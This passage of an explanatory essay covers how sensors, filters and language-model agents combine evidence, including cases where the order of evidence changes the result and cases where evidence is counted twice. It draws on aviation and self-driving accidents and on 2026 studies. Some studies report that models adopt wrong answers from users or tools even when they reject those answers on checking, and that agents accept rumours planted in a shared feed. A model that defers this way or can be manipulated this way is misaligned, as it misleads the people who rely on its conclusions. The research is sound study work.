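| Starts after normal operation has resumed | The computers hold the last valid value again |

On Flight 72, one unit began to produce spikes in its data. The manufacturer's simulations reproduced the first dive with a spike of 50.6 degrees at the end of the 1.2 seconds, while the other sensor showed 2.3 degrees. The computers took the mean, about 26 degrees, as the true angle, whereas the median would have stayed near 2.3 degrees. They pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, and for about 1.8 seconds the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

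The ATSB found that the computers had filtered out almost all of the many spikes, and that this was the only such dive in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. Holding the last valid value makes the result depend on the sequence of readings, but it also stopped most of the spikes. The flaw was that the computers did not check the reading at the end of the hold, and Airbus later redesigned the procedure.

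Timing also mattered within each flight computer, which had two channels that checked each other's output but sampled the angle of attack at slightly different moments. After a computer accepted a spike, its channels calculated different positions for the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, and the computer reported a fault. The ATSB thinks the spikes likely arose because the faulty unit attached one quantity's label to another's value before sending the data to the flight computers.

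### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

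The system predicted where an object would go from its class and earlier positions. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated an object of unknown class ("other") as stationary. Whenever the system changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions in its predictions.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
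|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

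The woman's earlier positions were evidence of her movement however the system classified her. But the designers tied this evidence to her provisional class, so the system lost it each time the class changed. Its prediction therefore depended on the order of the classes. Suppose the system classifies an object six times, three times as a vehicle and three times as a bicycle. It has three positions to work with if the three bicycle labels come last, but only one if the labels alternate. Deleting the poor sensor's report, which the robot later needed, was a similar mistake.

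The lost history mattered because the car still had time to stop. At 3.9 seconds before the impact, it was about 74 metres away and travelling at 44.8 mph. The system capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop, or about 62 metres with the one-second delay that Uber had built into emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. But the system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and the delay used up all but the last 0.2 seconds.

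The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the lost tracking history, as the probable cause of the crash. She was there to supervise the system, but her phone had distracted her. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors, and found that the company had not adequately managed the risks of a system that could fail to classify a pedestrian or predict her path. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes.

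## How language-model agents combine tool outputs

A language-model agent is a program built around a language model that can call tools, such as a search engine, a database or a sensor. Unlike a Kalman filter or a voxel map, it usually has no formula for combining pieces of evidence. The program adds each tool output to the model's input text, and any weighing of the evidence happens inside the model as it processes that text. In experiments, the result often depends on the order of the evidence, but whether early or late evidence counts for more varies from one experiment to another.

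### One text, read in sequence

Suppose a maintenance agent has to find out whether a valve is closed. The model generates a query for the sensor log, and the program runs the query and adds the output, "closed", to the end of the text. The model processes the text again and generates a query for the technician's notes, which list the valve as open. The program adds the notes below the log, and the model generates its answer.

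The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its attention mechanism represents each token using a weighted sum over other tokens. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, but most language models also encode each token's position, which affects the weights, and let a token draw only on the tokens before it. If the log comes before the notes, it can therefore affect how the model represents the notes, but not the reverse.

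A model needs information about order to distinguish "the valve closed before the pump started" from "the pump started before the valve closed", since both contain the same words. This also means that swapping two tool outputs may change the model's answer, depending on what it learned in training.

During a long task, the program running the agent may replace older tool outputs with a summary when the text grows too long, and the summary can omit details that matter later. For example, if it leaves out a sensor's serial number, the agent can't tell whether a later recall notice applies to that sensor. If the notice had come first, the agent could have checked the serial number against it.

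### A law for how models weigh a proposed answer

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose a formula for how a message changes a model's answer. In their example, a model has to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator wrongly reports 137. Let q(y) be the probability that the model gives to an answer y before it sees the report, and p(y) the probability afterwards. Then p(y) is proportional to:

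q(y)^(1+a) × exp[φ(y)]

The exponent 1 + a is the prior weight, which determines how much the model's earlier opinion counts. The tilt φ measures the push from the message, and is zero for every answer except the proposed one, v. For the log-odds of v against any other answer, the law becomes:

New log-odds = (1 + a) × old log-odds + φ(v)

These are natural logarithms, measured in nats, so a tilt of 3 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 20.

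If a = 0 and the tilt is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, this is Bayes' rule. Suppose the calculator is right 90% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over 100 wrong answers. It would report 137 90% of the time if the correct answer is 137 and 0.1% of the time if the correct answer is 127. The likelihood ratio is therefore 900, and the tilt should be its logarithm, 6.8. If half of the calculator's errors on this sum were 137, the ratio would be 18 and the tilt 2.9.

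If a = −1, the old log-odds drop out. With two possible answers, a tilt of 3 then puts the proposed answer at 95% whatever its earlier probability, just as an instruction to "set" a probability would under Jeffrey's rule. The law therefore covers order-independent updates that multiply the old odds by a Bayes factor, order-dependent updates that replace the old probability, and everything in between.

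Kawada and Kellis ran over ten million trials on twelve models from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The trials covered eight subjects, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and genetics. They recorded the probability a model gave each answer, then sent it a message proposing an answer and recorded the probabilities again. For a Bayesian, each extra nat of log-odds before the message should add one nat to the log-odds afterwards. In the nine models they tested on arithmetic, it added between 0.20 and 0.65 nats, and in 51 other combinations of model and subject, it added between 0.13 and 0.69.

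Models gave their earlier opinion a weight (the prior weight) of 0.30 to 0.85 when the proposed answer came from a user, but 0.00 to 0.44 when it came from a tool. Gemma-4-E4B had the 0.00 weight, meaning it discarded its earlier opinion completely. The name of the tool made little difference, but models adopted a user's wrong answer more often when the user introduced it with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe the answer is".

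Models may adopt a wrong answer even when they can recognise the error. Kawada and Kellis gave models logic puzzles with proposed solutions that broke at least one of the rules. Qwen3-32B rejected all of these solutions when its only task was to check them, but adopted every one when its task was to solve the puzzle. Each of the twelve models adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions it rejected when checking. The checks took place in separate trials, so a model didn't have its own verdict in its context when it solved the puzzle. Longer reasoning helped one model, Gemma-4-31B, which adopted 45% of wrong answers on a set of science problems when its reasoning was shortest and 21% when it was longest.

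A prior weight below 1 may be reasonable when there is only one message. If a model's initial probabilities are too extreme, moving them towards even odds corrects for its overconfidence. But it should make that correction only once. Under the law, the model discounts its current opinion, including what it learned from earlier messages, every time a message arrives.

### Why the later message wins

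The second message acts on the probabilities that the first one produced. Applying the law twice makes p(y) proportional to:

q(y)^((1+a)²) × exp[(1+a) × φ₁(y) + φ₂(y)]

If two messages would separately shift the log-odds of an answer by d₁ and d₂, the model multiplies the shift from whichever message comes first by 1 + a and leaves the other unchanged. The final log-odds are therefore a × (d₁ − d₂) higher when message 1 comes first than when message 2 does. Order matters unless a = 0 or the messages have the same effect.

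Suppose the maintenance agent starts undecided about the valve, a is −0.5, and each report has a tilt of 3. After the agent reads the log, its log-odds for "closed" are 3, a probability of 95%. After it reads the notes, the log-odds are 0.5 × 3 − 3 = −1.5, so it ends 82% confident that the valve is open. If it reads the notes first, it ends 82% confident that the valve is closed. A Bayesian would end at 50% in either order.

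With more messages, the earliest ones soon lose most of their influence. Suppose three independent sensors report "closed" and one reports "open", each with a tilt of 3:

| Order of reports | Final log-odds of "closed" | Probability of "closed" | Bayesian answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, closed, closed, open | −0.4 | 41% | 99.8% |
| Open, closed, closed, closed | 4.9 | 99.2% | 99.8% |

In the first order, the agent sides with one report against three because that one came last. Anna's repeated averaging had the same flaw. Discounting old evidence would make sense if the valve might have moved between reports, but the answer to a sum doesn't change.

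Kawada and Kellis tested pairs of messages in both orders on 300 arithmetic problems per model. As the law assumes, the second message's effect depended on the model's opinion after the first message. That opinion explained 39% to 74% of the variation in the second message's effect, while the model's opinion before either message explained at most 5%. The combined effect of two different messages was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and the difference was 39% to 71% of the first message's effect.

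Later messages weighed more, but by less than the law predicts. For each nat of difference between d₁ and d₂, swapping the messages moved the log-odds by 0.08 to 0.44 nats in favour of the later one, compared with the 0.47 to 0.91 nats predicted from the models' prior weights. In the valve example, where the difference is 6 nats, the later report would win with a probability of 56% to 79% at the measured rates, compared with a predicted 80% to 94%. The measured tilts were larger than those in the example, ranging from 7 to 36 nats, so even the weaker effect can matter. With two opposing tilts of 7 nats, the later report would win with a probability of 64% to 96%.

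The law also failed when the researchers repeated a tool message word for word. As written, the law predicts that the copy will influence the model again, but the models largely ignored it, as they should. This shows that a message's effect depends on what the model has already read.

### When the first item counts for more

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand et al., 2026) found an effect in the opposite direction. In its benchmark, a model reads the results of biology experiments and gives the probability that a related hypothesis is true, such as that a drug makes a gene more active in a certain type of cancer cell. To test for order effects, the researchers placed one strong supporting result in position 1, 4, 7 or 10 of a list of ten. The other nine results were neutral and always in the same order.

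They compared the models' belief when the strong result came first with their average belief when it came later. They measured belief in decibans (dB). One deciban is 0.1 in the base-10 logarithm of the odds, so an increase of 1 dB multiplies the odds by about 1.26. The models included Ibis0, which they had trained from a version of Qwen3 to give well-calibrated probabilities.

| Model | Effect of putting the strong result first | Probability when it comes first, if 50% otherwise |
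|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier version | +1.01 dB | 55.8% |
| Qwen3, immediate answer | +0.69 dB | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 dB | 51.2% |
| Ibis0, immediate answer | +0.18 dB | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 dB | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 dB | 48.4% |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 dB | 48.4% |

In four of the models, the result counted for more when it came first. It counted for slightly less in Claude Opus 5 and the reasoning version of Ibis0, and only GPT-5.6-sol showed no clear effect. Letting the model write out its reasoning shifted the effect by about half a deciban towards later positions in both Qwen3 and Ibis0. The classifier, which outputs a number directly instead of writing one, had the largest order effect but made the most accurate forecasts, so a model can be accurate on a benchmark and still be affected by the order of the evidence.

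These findings conflict with the arithmetic results less than they seem to. Kawada and Kellis tested two competing answers, whereas in this test nothing later in the list contradicted the strong result. If every new item halved the weight of what came before, a result in first place would keep only 1/512 of its effect after nine neutral ones. That would have made first place by far the weakest position, which it was not. The discount may apply only when a new message contains its own proposed answer, as in the case the law describes.

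The effects also differ in size. The largest in the table is about 0.23 nats, while swapping the valve reports would change the log-odds by about 0.5 to 2.6 nats at the rates measured for arithmetic. A small advantage for the first position could exist in both experiments and go unnoticed in one. Earlier studies that Igoe and colleagues cite fit this explanation. Some found that models favour early items in multiple-choice questions and long texts, while another found that models discount earlier evidence too much when it arrives in sequence.

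Both groups tested Qwen3, so the choice of models doesn't explain the difference. Whether the models reasoned before answering doesn't explain it either, because Kawada and Kellis scored immediate answers to the two-message problems, and immediate answers in the biology test favoured the first position.

A better comparison would present conflicting scientific results in both orders. Igoe and colleagues did this with matched pairs, in which one result supported the hypothesis and an invented one refuted it equally strongly. But they averaged the two orders because they were testing whether the pair's joint effect equalled the sum of the separate effects. The joint effect differed from the sum by 7.54 dB for Qwen3 answering immediately, a factor of 5.7 in the odds, but by only 0.26 dB for GPT-5.6-sol. For Qwen3, combining two results was a much larger source of error than the position of a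 single result.

### Comparison with a model that does commute

In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) compared language models with a conventional Gaussian process as surrogates, models that predict the outcome of costly experiments from the few already done. A Gaussian process assigns probabilities to whole curves and conditions them on the observed points. If its settings stay fixed, the order of the points doesn't affect its final state, because conditioning commutes.

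The researchers revealed the same points with the most informative first, with the least informative first, or in random order. The Gaussian process became steadily more certain and reached the same final state whatever the order. The language models' confidence fell and then recovered, reaching its low point earlier when the most informative points came first. Their final predictions could also differ between orders. In other runs, the researchers added a point that contradicted the rest, and the models recovered least when it came late.

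Lei and Cooper interpret the fall in confidence as a sign that the models were revising their beliefs, because each new point can only reduce the number of curves that fit. A Gaussian process with fixed settings calculates its uncertainty from where the points are, not from their values, so an unexpected value can't make it less certain. But a Bayesian who was unsure what type of curve to expect could properly become less certain after such a value, so falling confidence isn't a fault in itself. The difference in final predictions is harder to excuse, because the curve was fixed and the points were the same.

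These experiments asked for predictions without written reasoning, but they also show how a model's own words can affect its later judgements. When Lei and Cooper asked for several values in one reply, each prediction depended on those the model had already written. The resulting curves were more internally consistent than those produced by asking for each value separately, but less faithful to the observations. A maintenance agent that writes "the valve is probably closed" after reading the log may be influenced in the same way, because that sentence is part of its input when it reads the notes.

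### When the order changes what the agent finds

An agent also chooses its next tool based on what it has already read. In *Agentic Interpretation*, Mitchell and Wang (2026) discuss this for agents that check whether software is safe. Conventional programs that do this keep a list of parts to examine, and the order of the list affects how long the analysis takes but not its result. Mitchell and Wang warn that this guarantee fails when a language model examines the parts, because its response may depend on the context it has at the time.

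One proposed framework, not yet built or tested, grades the strongest evidence found for and against each claim as absent, weak or strong. It keeps the stronger of any two grades, so the same findings produce the same record in any order, but the order does affect what the findings are.

In an invented example, an agent searches broadly for problems with a component that reads incoming data and finds only weak evidence that it is safe. Other checks then show that no later part of the program would catch malformed data. The agent searches again, this time for flaws in how the component handles malformed data, and finds a published security warning. An agent that stopped after the broad search would have missed the warning, just as the valve robot missed the other report when it stopped checking sensors. Recording findings in an order-independent way can't recover evidence the agent never looked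 for.

The record has two other drawbacks. Two weak but independent findings never add up to a strong one, and a grade can't go down if its source turns out to be wrong. Mitchell and Wang suggest handling the second problem by resetting the affected grades and rerunning the analysis.

### Keeping the totals outside the model

Another approach is to let ordinary software do the adding. Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, describe a memory that tracks how reliable a model's advisors are, where the advisors are other language models. Each time someone verifies an answer, the memory updates two running totals:

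Λ = λI + Σ x xᵀ

b = Σ s x

Here x is a list of numbers describing the question, the advisor and the answer, and s is +1 if the answer was correct and −1 if it was wrong. λI represents the memory's starting state. The memory calculates its reliability estimates from Λ and b alone. Both are sums, so the memory is order-independent for the same reason as the running totals of thermometer readings.

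Suppose the memory tracks only which advisor gave an answer, and λ = 1. Each advisor's estimate starts at 50%. If an advisor gives two correct answers and then a wrong one, its estimate goes to 66%, 72% and then 59%. If the wrong answer comes first, the estimate goes to 34%, 50% and then 59%.

The system uses these estimates to reduce the attention that the model pays to less reliable advisors, and to decide whether the model should read their advice at all. Let T be the estimated reliability of the best advisor, κ the model's estimated accuracy by itself, ρ its accuracy with trustworthy advice, and δ the accuracy it loses with bad advice. Its expected accuracy with advice is:

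T × ρ + (1 − T) × (κ − δ)

If a model is right 65% of the time by itself and 85% of the time with correct advice, and misleading advice lowers its accuracy by 20 points, it should use the advice when at least 50% of the advice is correct. If the model could reach 80% by itself and the other figures stayed the same, at least 80% of the advice would have to be correct.

In one experiment, Feng and colleagues replaced a growing share of the advisors' answers with fluent but wrong ones. On the harder set of tasks, the model Qwen3-14B gave these results:

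| Share of misleading advice | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without advice | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy with advice but no memory | 69.8% | 65.6% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 50.6% |
| Accuracy with BaRe-Mem | 76.1% | 72.8% | 71.6% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| Questions on which BaRe-Mem used advice | 90% | 83% | 76% | 61% | 21% |

The option to ignore all advice was essential. A version that weighted the advisors but always consulted them eventually became less accurate than the model without advice. The memory needs verified answers to learn from, but about 170 were enough for a clear improvement.

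The proof covers only the memory. When the model reads the advice, it still reads it in some order, and changing how much attention each advisor gets doesn't remove the effect of position. The proof also assumes that the inputs to the totals are fixed. This is true of the descriptions of the answers, but the system learns ρ and δ from its past values of T and κ. If it stores those values as they were when each question arrived, a different order of questions will produce different inputs.

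Equal weighting also makes an agent slow to adjust when an advisor changes. If a developer replaces the model behind an advisor, a hundred results from the old version still count as much as a hundred from the new one. OctoMap avoids this kind of delay by limiting its log-odds, but its result can then depend on the order of the evidence.

### Reshuffling the outputs or redesigning the model

An agent could also read the same tool outputs in several orders and average its answers. For the two valve reports, this would average 82% and 18% to the correct 50%. But removing the effect of order doesn't always give the right answer. With three reports of "closed" and one of "open", the law with a = −0.5 predicts these results:

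| Position of the "open" report | Probability of "closed" |
|---|---|
| First | 99.2% |
| Second | 98.4% |
| Third | 93.2% |
| Fourth | 40.7% |
| Average | 82.9% |

The average no longer depends on the order of the reports, but it is well below the Bayesian answer of 99.8%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 94.3%, which is still too low because the model discounts earlier reports in every order.

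Trying every order of the tool outputs becomes impractical, since ten outputs have over 3.6 million possible orders. A random sample of orders takes less computation but makes the result only approximately order-independent. Many tool outputs also make sense only in their original order. If an agent reads a file, edits it and reads it again, swapping the two readings would make it look as if the agent had undone its own change.

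A designer could instead build order-independence into the model. The model would give every tool output the same range of positions and prevent the outputs from attending to each other, while letting the question at the end attend to all of them. Swapping two outputs would then only reorder the terms in a sum, which would not change the result. If it mattered when something happened, the output would need to include a time stamp.

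This design would make it harder for the model to interpret one output in light of another. If the technician noted that the sensor was faulty, the model's representation of the log couldn't reflect this, even if the notes came first. The model would have to connect the two when it read the question. It could learn to do so, but the design guarantees only that its answer would be the same in either order, not that it would discount the faulty sensor.

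## Order-independent totals that are too confident

An agent can reach the same answer whatever order it sees the evidence in and still be badly wrong. The usual cause is double counting, in which the agent treats several reports of a single observation as separate evidence.

Suppose a sensor reports that a valve is closed, with a likelihood ratio of 4. Three programs read the sensor's log, and each sends this report to a maintenance robot. If the robot starts at 50% and multiplies its odds by 4 for each message, it ends at 64 to 1, or 98%. The correct odds are 4 to 1, or 80%, because all three messages come from one observation. The robot reaches 98% whichever message it reads first, so shuffling the messages would not reveal the mistake.

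### Readings that share an error

Exact copies are the extreme case. More often, each report has some error of its own and some in common with the others, as with Garber's repeated glances through the same steam. Suppose n thermometers measure the same water, each with an error of variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of the summed errors is nσ² plus ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives:

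Variance of the mean = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If ρ is 0, this is σ²/n, the figure a robot gets by adding precisions. If ρ is 1, it is σ², however many thermometers there are. With a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, a robot that assumes independence gets these results:

| Readings | Claimed standard deviation | True standard deviation | How often the claimed 95% range contains the true value |
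|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 22% |

The true standard deviation never falls below 0.71, because averaging can't remove the error that the readings share. Extra readings therefore barely improve the estimate, but the standard deviation the robot reports keeps falling, so the robot becomes far too confident.

The formula also implies that n correlated readings are worth n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. Here, ten readings are worth about 1.8, and adding more never brings the total above 2. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents, shows that this discount is exact if the errors follow bell curves with equal variances and equal correlations.

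Gammelli and colleagues note that a robot's data streams may be correlated because they share random disturbances, because they rely on the same map, or because one already includes measurements from the other. Engineers who don't know the correlation can look for signs of it by comparing a filter's actual errors with its computed uncertainty. In tests where they know the true value, the squared error divided by the computed variance should average 1. For the ten thermometers it would average 5.5.

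### Modular updates

Designers have often assumed independence without stating it. Horvitz and Heckerman (2014), in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty*, a paper that dates from 1985, call an update modular if the effect of a piece of evidence doesn't depend on the evidence the agent already has. Bayes' rule is not modular in general. Writing λ(E₂ | E₁) for the likelihood ratio of E₂ for an agent that already has E₁:

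λ(E₁ & E₂) = λ(E₁) × λ(E₂ | E₁)

A modular rule replaces the last term with λ(E₂), which is correct if the two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent. But for the robot's second message, λ(E₂ | E₁) is 1, while a modular rule uses 4.

Modularity is attractive because experts can give a number for each piece of evidence separately, and engineers can maintain the system without considering how every pair of findings interacts. Horvitz and Heckerman found the assumption of modularity in two early medical programs, MYCIN and INTERNIST-1. MYCIN used rules to link findings to hypotheses, such as a *Staphylococcus* infection. Each rule had a certainty factor between −1 and 1 for how much the finding should change belief in the hypothesis.

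MYCIN's creators also wanted the order of the evidence to make no difference. The companion paper, *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 2013), shows that under their original definition it did. That definition measured a rise in probability as a share of the distance to 100%, and a fall as a share of the distance to zero. Starting from 40%, a factor of 0.7 raises the probability to 82%, and a factor of −0.5 then lowers it to 41%. In the reverse order, the probability falls to 20% and then rises to 76%.

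Heckerman corrected this by defining the factors in terms of changes in log-odds, which add up to the same total in any order. But he also showed that if the factors have to be modular, the only reasonable assumption is that the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent. A program using his definition would therefore still count two related symptoms as separate evidence.

Conditional independence is especially hard to satisfy with more than two competing hypotheses. Suppose a patient has exactly one of three diseases, and two symptoms are independent given each disease. The modular rule also requires the symptoms to be independent among patients who don't have the third disease. But among those patients, the first symptom may indicate which of the other two diseases they have, and so help predict the second symptom, which violates the requirement.

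Order-independence doesn't require modularity. The reports from the sensor and its unreliable relay had the same combined effect in either order, even though each report's effect depended on which came first.

### Data incest

An agent may also double count its own report, which engineers call data incest. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (Hamdi and Krishnamurthy, 2013) gives the example of someone who posts a poor restaurant rating. A second person reads it and, partly because of it, also posts a poor rating. The first person sees the second rating, takes it as confirmation, and posts another poor rating.

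In a larger network, counting the same evidence twice can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a good meal adds 1 bit to the log-odds that a restaurant is good, and a bad meal subtracts 1 bit. Five people each start with a 50% belief that the restaurant is good. The first two each have a bad meal, and the other three each have a good one. The third and fourth people each hear from the first two, and the fifth hears from the third and fourth.

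| Person | What they add up | Log-odds that the restaurant is good |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | Own bad meal | −1 each |
| Third and fourth | −1 − 1, plus own good meal | −1 each |
| Fifth, assuming independence | −1 − 1, plus own good meal | −1 (33%) |
| Fifth, counting each meal once | Three good meals and two bad | +1 (67%) |

The fifth person counts both bad meals twice, whichever friend speaks first. To correct this, the fifth person can add the third and fourth people's log-odds, then subtract the first and second people's. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy derive the weights for this kind of correction in any network from a record of who passed information to whom.

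The fifth person can make this correction only if they also hear from the first two directly, because otherwise they don't have the figures they need to subtract. In general, exact removal is possible if and only if each agent has a direct link from everyone whose opinion gets a non-zero weight. In the proposed system, an administrator who can see all the ratings and links does the calculation. The method doesn't cover networks whose structure the administrator doesn't know.

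To reduce the problem, Gammelli and colleagues recommend that robots send each other the differences between their measurements and predictions, where possible, instead of complete estimates. These differences are closer to independent because they leave out most of what the sending robot already believed.

### Covariance intersection

If nobody knows how two estimates are correlated, a robot can combine them cautiously by covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997. Suppose the estimates are x_A and x_B, with variances P_A and P_B. The robot chooses a weight ω between 0 and 1 and calculates:

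1/P = ω/P_A + (1 − ω)/P_B

x = P × [ω × x_A/P_A + (1 − ω) × x_B/P_B]

The weights here add up to 1, so combining an estimate with a copy of itself leaves it unchanged. Ordinary addition of precisions would give each estimate a weight of 1. The same formulas work for several quantities at once if covariance matrices replace the variances.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) describes the guarantee that made the method popular: the claimed variance is never smaller than the true one. The guarantee assumes that the original estimates don't understate their own variances. According to *State Estimation* (2026), the guarantee holds for any choice of ω, but the results are pessimistic because the method treats all the data as fully correlated and can't benefit from independent information.

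When two thermometers each have a variance of 1, the method gives a combined variance of 1 whatever the weight. If their errors are in fact independent, the average of the two readings has a variance of 0.5, so the robot reports only half the precision it has. For a single quantity, the method never gives more precision than the better of the two estimates has.

Covariance intersection is more useful when the estimates cover several quantities. Suppose one estimate of a robot's position has a variance of 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, and another has variances of 4 and 1. With ω = 1/2, the combined variance is 1.6 in each direction. Assuming independence would give 0.8. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) illustrates the same trade-off, in which the robot uses a wider range to get a guarantee that holds even when the correlation is unknown.

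Covariance intersection can also bring order effects back. If a robot combines estimates of equal variance one at a time with ω = 1/2, it averages its current estimate equally with each new one, as Anna did with her friends' opinions. Readings of 20, 20 and 30 degrees then give 25, but the same readings in the order 30, 20, 20 give 22.5. The robot can avoid this by combining all the original estimates at once, with weights that add up to 1.

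### How language models weigh reports from one source

Kawada and Kellis found that models largely ignored word-for-word repetitions of a tool message. But they warn that dependence is often less visible, because three agents may share a model family, a document collection or a tool, and their agreement can then look like confirmation. In experiments described in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read a shared feed, and acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50% both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the case.

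*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measured how well models account for partly dependent reports. In each of 2,976 problems, two sources gave three reports each about a yes-or-no question, and each report had a 65% chance of being correct. The researchers set the correlation between reports from the same source at 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. The prompt included the starting probability, the source of each report and the process that generated the errors, so every problem had an exact Bayesian answer.

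If all six reports agree and the starting probability is 50%, the correct final probability is 98% at a correlation of 0 and 78% at a correlation of 1. At a correlation of 0.3, a second agreeing report from the same source counts about half as much as an independent report, and a third report counts less than a fifth as much.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right answer on nearly every problem. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted at every level. When the three reports were fully dependent, it gave them nearly the weight of three independent ones.

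The researchers also tested a common remedy, an instruction to count only the first report from each source. The table shows the effect on Haiku's error, which is the average squared difference between its probability and the exact one.

| Correlation within a source | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Haiku's weight | Change in Haiku's error when told to count once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 | +0.0295 |
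| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | +0.0066 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | −0.0095 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 | −0.0302 |

The instruction helped Haiku when the reports were close to copies and hurt it when they contained separate information. It could only hurt Opus and Sol, which already weighed the reports correctly. At a correlation of 0, it raised their error from almost 0 to 0.044, or a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

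GPT-6 Luna usually stayed too close to the starting probability. The instruction reduced its error by 0.014 at a correlation of 0, although Luna rarely gave the answer the instruction called for. Luna and Haiku ran without extended reasoning, while Opus and Sol used a little, which may explain some of the difference between the pairs.

The count-once rule is also order-dependent. If a source gives two "yes" reports and one "no", the rule counts a "yes" or a "no" depending on which came first. Taking each source's majority answer avoids this. At a correlation of 0, a model that followed the majority rule exactly would also have an error of 0.019 instead of 0.045.

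Opus and Sol did well partly because the prompt gave them the details they needed. With those details, both matched the full-information answer in all 998 problems. In an exploratory follow-up, Shao and colleagues withheld the exact error process and described the dependence only in words. Opus then matched that answer in 319 of the 998 problems and Sol in 435. The answer depends on numbers the models no longer had, so the drop doesn't show that they reasoned badly.

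### Training on reports with known lineage

Another approach is to train a model to use a record of where each report came from. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*. In one example, a valve has a 65% chance of being open, and Ava, who has been right eight times out of ten, measures it as open. Cleo then repeats the result, citing Ava's report and making no new measurement.

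Huang and colleagues treat a source's reliability as uncertain, so Ava's record gives her report a likelihood ratio of 3. The correct probability that the valve is open is therefore 85%. Counting Cleo's report as an equally reliable new measurement would raise it to 94%.

The researchers trained one version of each model only on correct probabilities. They trained another with additional penalties for three kinds of error:

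- Changing its answer when a report only relayed earlier evidence.
- Responding by the wrong amount to new evidence, including when it followed relays.
- Giving different answers when two new pieces of evidence swapped places.

They then gave the models eight relays in a row. With ordinary training, Qwen's log-odds moved by an average of 1.01 nats, enough to take a belief from 50% to 73%. With the additional penalties, they moved by 0.09 nats, enough to take it from 50% to 52%. The results for Phi were similar. Both models' errors in responding to new evidence also fell by 41% to 44%.

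The models learned to distinguish relays from new measurements rather than simply ignoring later reports. When a relay was compared with a new measurement that had the same author and result, Qwen's responses to the two differed by 78% of the correct amount after training with the penalties, but by only 3% after ordinary training. Training with the penalties also reduced data incest in a simulation where simulated people repeated the model's own conclusions back to it, more often when the model was more confident.

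To find out what each penalty contributed, the researchers compared versions of Qwen from one training run each:

| Penalties used | Average change when two reports swap places | Average change after eight relays |
|---|---|---|
| Relays | 0.118 nats | 0.098 nats |
| Relays and new evidence | 0.043 nats | 0.075 nats |
| Relays, new evidence and order | 0.036 nats | 0.096 nats |

The order penalty reduced order-dependence but made the model more sensitive to relays. Both effects were at most about half a percentage point, and another training run might give a different result. Most of the improvement in order-dependence came when the researchers added the penalty for new evidence, along with extra training examples that combined reports. So there is no sign that training for order-independence alone protects a model against double counting.

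The method also assumes the lineage is complete and correct, and Huang and colleagues didn't test what happens when it isn't. If a record wrongly labels a relay as a new measurement, the model may count the evidence twice. The opposite mistake may make the model discard evidence. The training also generalized poorly to starting probabilities and track records outside the range the models had seen.

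### Whether order-independence is to blame

A defender of order-independence can reply that the fault in all these cases lies in the independence assumption. As a point of logic, this is right. The correct combined likelihood ratio of two reports is:

P(E₁ & E₂ | H) / P(E₁ & E₂ | not-H)

This method gives the same result in either order, however closely the reports are related. A robot that used it for the sensor's three relayed messages would stay at 80%, whichever message came first.

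The reply works less well for the order-independent totals that agents actually keep, because an agent that adds each report to a running total and then forgets the report can't tell whether the next one has already been counted.

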